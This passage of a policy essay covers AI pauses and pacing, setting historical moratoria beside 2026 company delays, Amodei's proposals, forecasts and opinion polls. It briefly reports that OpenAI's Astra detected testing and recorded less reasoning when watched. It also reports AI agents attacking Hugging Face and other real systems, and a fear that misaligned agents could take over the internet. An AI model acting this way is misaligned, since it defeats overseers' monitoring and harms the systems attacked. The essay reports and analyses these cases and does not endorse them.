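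The moratorium probably did little to hold back research, since scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. It may not have prevented any harm, though. James Watson, who signed the letter, came to regret it. The moratorium also came before there was much money in the field. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard team to copy the insulin gene. The San Francisco group used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe, then destroyed the results and started again.

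### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities, for example so they can learn which strains could start a pandemic. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue.

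The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects before funding them. By early 2019 its reviewers had cleared two flu projects. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the pause did or whether it prevented an outbreak.

The pause covered only federal funding, so private and foreign funders could still pay for the same experiments. It also required officials to judge in advance what an experiment would do. In 2016, NIH staff asked whether the pause covered coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, was supporting with federal money. The NIH accepted that it did not, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. A regulator deciding which AI training runs to forbid would also have to judge in advance what each run would produce.

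### Golden Rice

Golden Rice was delayed even though nobody ordered a pause. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had modified rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and make infections such as measles more deadly. Safety rules for modified crops slowed the work, Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, and protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow the rice commercially, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024.

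*The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life because Golden Rice was delayed by about a decade. A young child who dies loses 30 to 60 years, depending on whether economists discount the later ones. If the whole loss came from child deaths, there were roughly 23,000 to 47,000 of them.

The number of deaths from vitamin A deficiency is uncertain, as is the share of the harm that Golden Rice could prevent. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates wrote that the deficiency caused one to two million preventable deaths a year. A 2015 study in The Lancet Global Health by Gretchen Stevens and colleagues attributed about 106,000 deaths in 2013 to it. An earlier forecast for India, by Stein, Sachdev and Qaim, found that Golden Rice might remove 9 to 59 per cent of the harm from the deficiency there.

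Researchers also disagree about what caused the delay. The first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much came only in 2005. A later line yielded poorly in field trials. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in poor countries, think such problems explain more of the delay than opposition from activists does. Potrykus blames excessive regulation. Meanwhile, vitamin supplements reached many of the same children. Experts still disagree about how much harm the delay of this one crop did, so a precise estimate for AI is unlikely.

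### How AI compares

Both moratoria in biology held because few people could break them, funders or colleagues could see what those people were doing, and nobody stood to make much money by continuing. A harmful delay, such as that of Golden Rice, can last for the same reasons. The rice had few developers, its trials grew in open fields, and no company expected enough profit to fight hard for it.

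| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break a pause | Scientists in a small field | Mainly researchers with federal grants | A few American companies and their Chinese rivals |
| How others could tell | Published papers | Grant applications and reports | Large data centers are easy to see, but the work inside them is not |
| Money at stake | Very little before 1976 | Research grants | Companies worth a trillion dollars or more |

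Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which is the feature of AI most favorable to a moratorium. But no single funder has the power over these companies that the NIH had over biologists, whose money it could withdraw if they broke its rules.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* draws a lesson about detection from the 1963 nuclear test ban. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, because they could not detect tests there. AI development is also hard to detect, because a data center where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

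Commercial incentives are the least favorable part of the comparison between AI and past moratoria. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals like today's AI companies rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may, as they did at Asilomar. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so its managers now also answer to investors who bought shares expecting growth.

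### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It proposed that companies and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if companies did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who started an AI company the same year. No company announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so complying might have changed little there.

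People disagreed at the time about whether a pause would help. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, objected that only governments could enforce one, and that letting governments stop a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that September, Nora Belrose, who works on AI safety, argued that researchers learn by studying the strongest models, and that during a pause they would perfect methods that work on GPT-4 but may fail on its successors. She also argued that chips would keep improving, so companies could make a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended. Supporters of a pause wanted the time mainly for laws and international agreements, which take years to negotiate however good the models are. In his summary of the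 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander described one option as a "surgical pause". The reasoning is that developers can probably stop for only a limited time, so they should wait to pause until models are advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet too dangerous.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do both, and he calls them an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. He believes that spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

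This argument is persuasive about laboratory research, because in 2023 METR's investigators could not have studied agents faking their own records when no agent could have run such an attack. It is less persuasive about institutions, since governments could have started work on inspection methods and treaties in 2023 without better models. By the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies were complaining that those tools did not exist.

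### The employees' letter and the delays of 2026

The main point of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 28, 2026, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter asks the US government to back international work on controlling the speed of automated AI development, through both technology and rules. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and the total later passed 1,200.

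The open letter from frontier lab employees does not call for a slowdown yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses it as a request to prepare for future coordination. Its limited request probably helped it attract signatures, but also makes it weak evidence that the signatories would accept a pause.

Some AI models have already been delayed, in some cases by the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

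| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude Mythos | Anthropic | February to June |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, through export controls | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's biggest training run | OpenAI | A few weeks |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November |

During its pause, OpenAI learned of reasons to doubt that Astra was safe but did not change its plans. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that the company stopped the run to tighten security and test Astra further. About half the time, Astra could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway. In early September, OpenAI's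 chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic's delay in November applies only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, except in work on safety and security.

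Outsiders cannot verify most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors in October. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

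Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

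He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators, who can check whether it is keeping its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

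The second step could be illegal without government help. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American antitrust law may treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a conspiracy to restrict output. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so Congress might have to create an exemption. Companies that sincerely want to coordinate therefore have good reason to involve the government.

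The November essay turns to legislation. Amodei wants a federal law with five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
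- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds until its safety measures had caught up.

Congress could limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, but Amodei prefers thresholds, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

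A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had controlled the risks at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI would measure the levels partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. The proposal also doesn't specify what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

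### How much time the measures would gain

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but forecasters think his measures would gain much less. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research while pretraining is on hold and can apply what it learns when training starts. The delay could still be worthwhile, since its main purpose was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

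A waiting period, by contrast, has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, and Amodei compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers still using the old model do work that would have taken about 54.5 days with the new one, so they lose about five and a half days. If each model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days.

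Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model to see how long a wait would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
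| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures are also very uncertain medians, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, an agency would have to extend the wait well beyond 90 days to gain the year or two that Amodei wants.

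### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stop new companies from challenging Anthropic, because only rich, established firms could afford to comply. It also questions the independence of evaluators such as METR. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

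The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but finds that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply to join them. Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, whereas The American Conservative objects to the burden of regulation itself.

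Anthropic's lobbying is some evidence for both critics' arguments. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the November essay. But according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. He said it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. One of the company's top lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft.

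In reply, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, while the debate over AI is public and many people distrust the industry. Amodei's current proposals also include terms that a company seeking protection would not normally request, such as letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm caused by their negligence. A law can exempt small developers, as California's SB 53 already does from most of its duties. The best test of Anthropic's sincerity will be whether it lobbies for a bill that contains the five principles.

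### What slowing down would cost

Pacing delays benefits as well as dangers. If the earlier estimates for a one-year pause scale with its length, a 126-day delay would lead to about 135,000 to 8.6 million additional deaths. Even at the higher figure, the delay would prevent more deaths among people now alive than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 1,000. Like Plan A, 80,000 Hours argues that people have barely begun to exploit today's models.

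Trump's main objection to slowing AI is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones, for instance by training on their models' outputs. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might fall back by almost six months. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more, though probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases is therefore the safest option for the American lead, but it does the least to slow AI because it does not slow research inside companies.

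Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports to keep that lead. A column in The New Indian Express argues that there is an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that is behind stops trying to overtake a paused leader once it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. According to the column, sharing evidence about incidents would therefore do more than restricting chips, but the September essay has only one sentence about sharing such evidence.

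### Whether pacing is too weak

Supporters of a halt think Amodei's plan would let companies get much too close to the danger. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating. Sanders compared it to easing off the gas while driving toward a cliff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also doubts that required tests and reports would constrain a company that wanted to evade them.

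Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to capability thresholds in particular. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a new model will be, so a regulator who approves models one at a time may let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Limits on the computing power used for AI research would not require that judgment, though more efficient methods would make the limits less effective.

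Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland answers that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, then try to negotiate. If that failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

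Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. If so, the dispute is mostly about China and verification, and better inspections could settle much of it. If not, the dispute is about how soon researchers can make superintelligence safe and how much people lose by waiting.

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen went to court rather than wait for legislation or voluntary restraint, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about the technology. Private plaintiffs who sue under the state's main unfair competition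 law must show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the worst harm lies in the future. If the nonprofits won, a judge could enforce the halt against all five companies, but not against their rivals in China.

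## What the public and experts say they want and expect

The nonprofits suing AI companies want a court to impose a halt, and polls give some idea of whether the public wants one too. Surveys can measure what people would accept, which problems they put first and where they disagree, but not whether China would keep to a treaty or whether a safety test works. Forecasts are similarly limited, because a large group of experts can agree on a date and still be wrong.

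### For or against AI

Most Americans are wary of AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, each with between 1,320 and 3,488 respondents. In June, the Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned, 9 per cent were more excited, and 37 per cent said equally both. In October, Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42 per cent said good while 57 per cent said bad. The share who are positive can therefore be 9 or 42 per cent, depending largely on whether the pollster offers a middle answer.

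All five surveys recruited people at random, and all received more negative than positive answers. Roser left out polls of volunteers because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans holding that view. Roughly a quarter of adults thought the pace was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

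The result is close to the 63 per cent who said "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew ran its survey in February, months before companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real systems. The two polls can't show whether those incidents changed opinion, because they offered different answer options. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Among the rest, 75 per cent said "too quickly", so concern could even have fallen.

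In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors caution. Already, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

None of this shows which policy people want, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might favor a ban, stricter tests, or more time for workers to retrain.

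### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

Four polls offer a more direct choice. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options, and Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report, lists the results for each. Politico's poll offered a pause or continued development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked about the two main parts of the Sanders–Casar bill together (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026)). The oldest poll comes from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

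| Poll | Sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults | Stop until someone can evaluate safety / slow down / keep the current pace / go faster | 30% / 47% / 14% / 5% |
| Politico, September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause to reduce risks / continue / don't know | 48% / 31% / 22% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support / oppose a pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% / 25% |
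| Fox News, December 12–15, 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks / advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% / 20% |

Support for some kind of stop ranges from 30 to 68 per cent in polls from the same month, probably in large part because only some of them offer a middle option. People who want to slow AI development can say so in Quinnipiac's poll, but in Politico's they have to choose between a pause and no change. If two in five of them chose a pause, Quinnipiac's 30 per cent would rise to about 49, close to Politico's result. If four in five did, it would rise to about 68, matching the Data for Progress poll.

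CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults that September, also found that people wanted to slow development but very few wanted to stop it completely. Quinnipiac may have found more support for stopping because the stop it described would last only until someone had evaluated the systems. Quinnipiac's poll deserves more weight because it used random telephone numbers, whereas YouGov's respondents are volunteers.

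About three-quarters of Americans appear to want AI to develop more slowly than it does now, but fewer than half of that group appear to prefer stopping development to slowing it. Support for a permanent ban is much less clear because the Data for Progress question combined the ban with a pause, so people who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

The most popular proposal in these polls, requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, is a form of targeted risk management. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported this even if it slowed development, and 9 per cent did not. Since 77 per cent also wanted to slow or stop development, at least 63 per cent must have wanted both, so most Americans don't treat rules and slower development as alternatives.

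In a Quinnipiac poll reported by 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, 81 per cent of respondents put safety ahead of innovation, and 69 per cent thought it important to stay competitive with China. At least half must have given both answers. People who gave both might welcome a treaty that binds both countries but oppose a pause that binds only American companies.

These questions left out much of the downside of waiting. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development and Fox mentioned foreign competition, but neither mentioned that new medicines might arrive later. Support for a long halt might be lower among people who had considered that delay, and it might be higher among people who had just read about the attack on Hugging Face.

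### What people want from government

None of the polls in the table offered steering as an option, but AP-NORC asked about some of its goals. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents could call every goal important, so their answers don't show what they would give up to protect jobs.

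Americans agree much less about who should be in charge, so a politician could lose majority support for regulation over which agency gets the power. In the Fox poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). But AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job with AI.

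### Worrying about extinction and expecting it

Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent said they were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The combined 73 per cent has become a popular statistic, but it does not show how many people expect a catastrophe, because a person can be very concerned about a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

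Questions about likelihood get lower numbers:

- In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI's growth would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More people saw a high risk of hacking (73 per cent), job losses (65 per cent) and greater inequality (54 per cent).
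- In Politico's September poll, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.
- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Only 6 per cent of the voters in the last poll ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some may not fully believe what they told the pollster, or may think politicians can do nothing about AI. The poll was taken before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, so voters may care more about AI now. Still, the result suggests that supporters of a halt cannot count on people who back a policy in a survey to vote for it.

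In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Controls on weapons and hacking address harmful use by humans more directly than alignment research does.

### What experts expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with the American public. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees in August 2026, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

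| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |

The two groups nearly agree about what AI can do now and disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. About a quarter of each think current AI can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report. The report argues that if privileged access to the models explained the disagreement, staff would also rate today's AI more highly.

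Anthropic's employees may be right to expect rapid progress, since they watch models improve every day. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the company's value depends on such expectations. Nine in ten of the employees, compared with 38 per cent of the public, expect AI to be able to carry out a study by itself by 2027, a forecast that will soon be easy to check.

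*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median researcher put a 5 per cent probability on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group was asked about this happening specifically because people could not control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so wording affects experts' answers too, and neither number measures the risk.

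The same researchers disagreed about which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 38 per cent faster and 27 per cent the current speed. Support for slowing down was much higher among the public in YouGov's poll that year. Researchers know more about the technology, but their careers benefit from its growth, and many may have changed their minds since AI agents began attacking real companies.

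### Richer and poorer countries

Opinion is often more favorable outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about products and services that use AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Britain, one of the more anxious countries, 62 per cent were nervous and 29 per cent were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Across all 32 countries, an average of 50 per cent were nervous.

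This pattern seems to offer only limited support for Bostrom's claim that people in poorer countries have more reason to want superintelligence soon because they have fewer years left on average. The questions were about products such as chatbots, and enjoying a translation app is very different from accepting a chance of extinction in return for a longer life.

The pattern also has many exceptions. In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to a Russian report in The Insider, *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, yet Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) groups it with its more optimistic Southeast Asian neighbors. Income may not be the cause even where the pattern holds. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions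 around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers the previous year's survey, links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook, so people in a poor country can be hopeful about AI because their economy is growing.

National averages can also mislead about individuals. In the Gallup survey, people who used AI more often were generally more optimistic about it. Yet Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful. From the national averages alone, a reader could conclude that using AI makes people afraid of it. Similarly, a poor country could be enthusiastic on average because its richer citizens are.

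The poorest people may hardly appear in those averages. Ipsos does most of its interviews online, and in countries such as Indonesia and South Africa its respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population. Bostrom's argument covers farmers with no internet connection, but they are very unlikely to be in the sample.

Age is a somewhat better test, because Bostrom also expects older people to prefer an earlier launch, and pollsters can compare age groups within one country. American polls conflict. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about AI's pace than people over 60, as he would predict. But in a YouGov (2026) poll from May and June, 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults.

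Bostrom's claim is about what would benefit the world's poor, so even a perfect survey of them would not settle it. Someone might gain from an earlier launch without knowing it, or might understand the gamble and refuse it for their children's sake. A survey could measure how many would refuse, which matters a great deal if, as Häggström thinks, developers need most people's consent.
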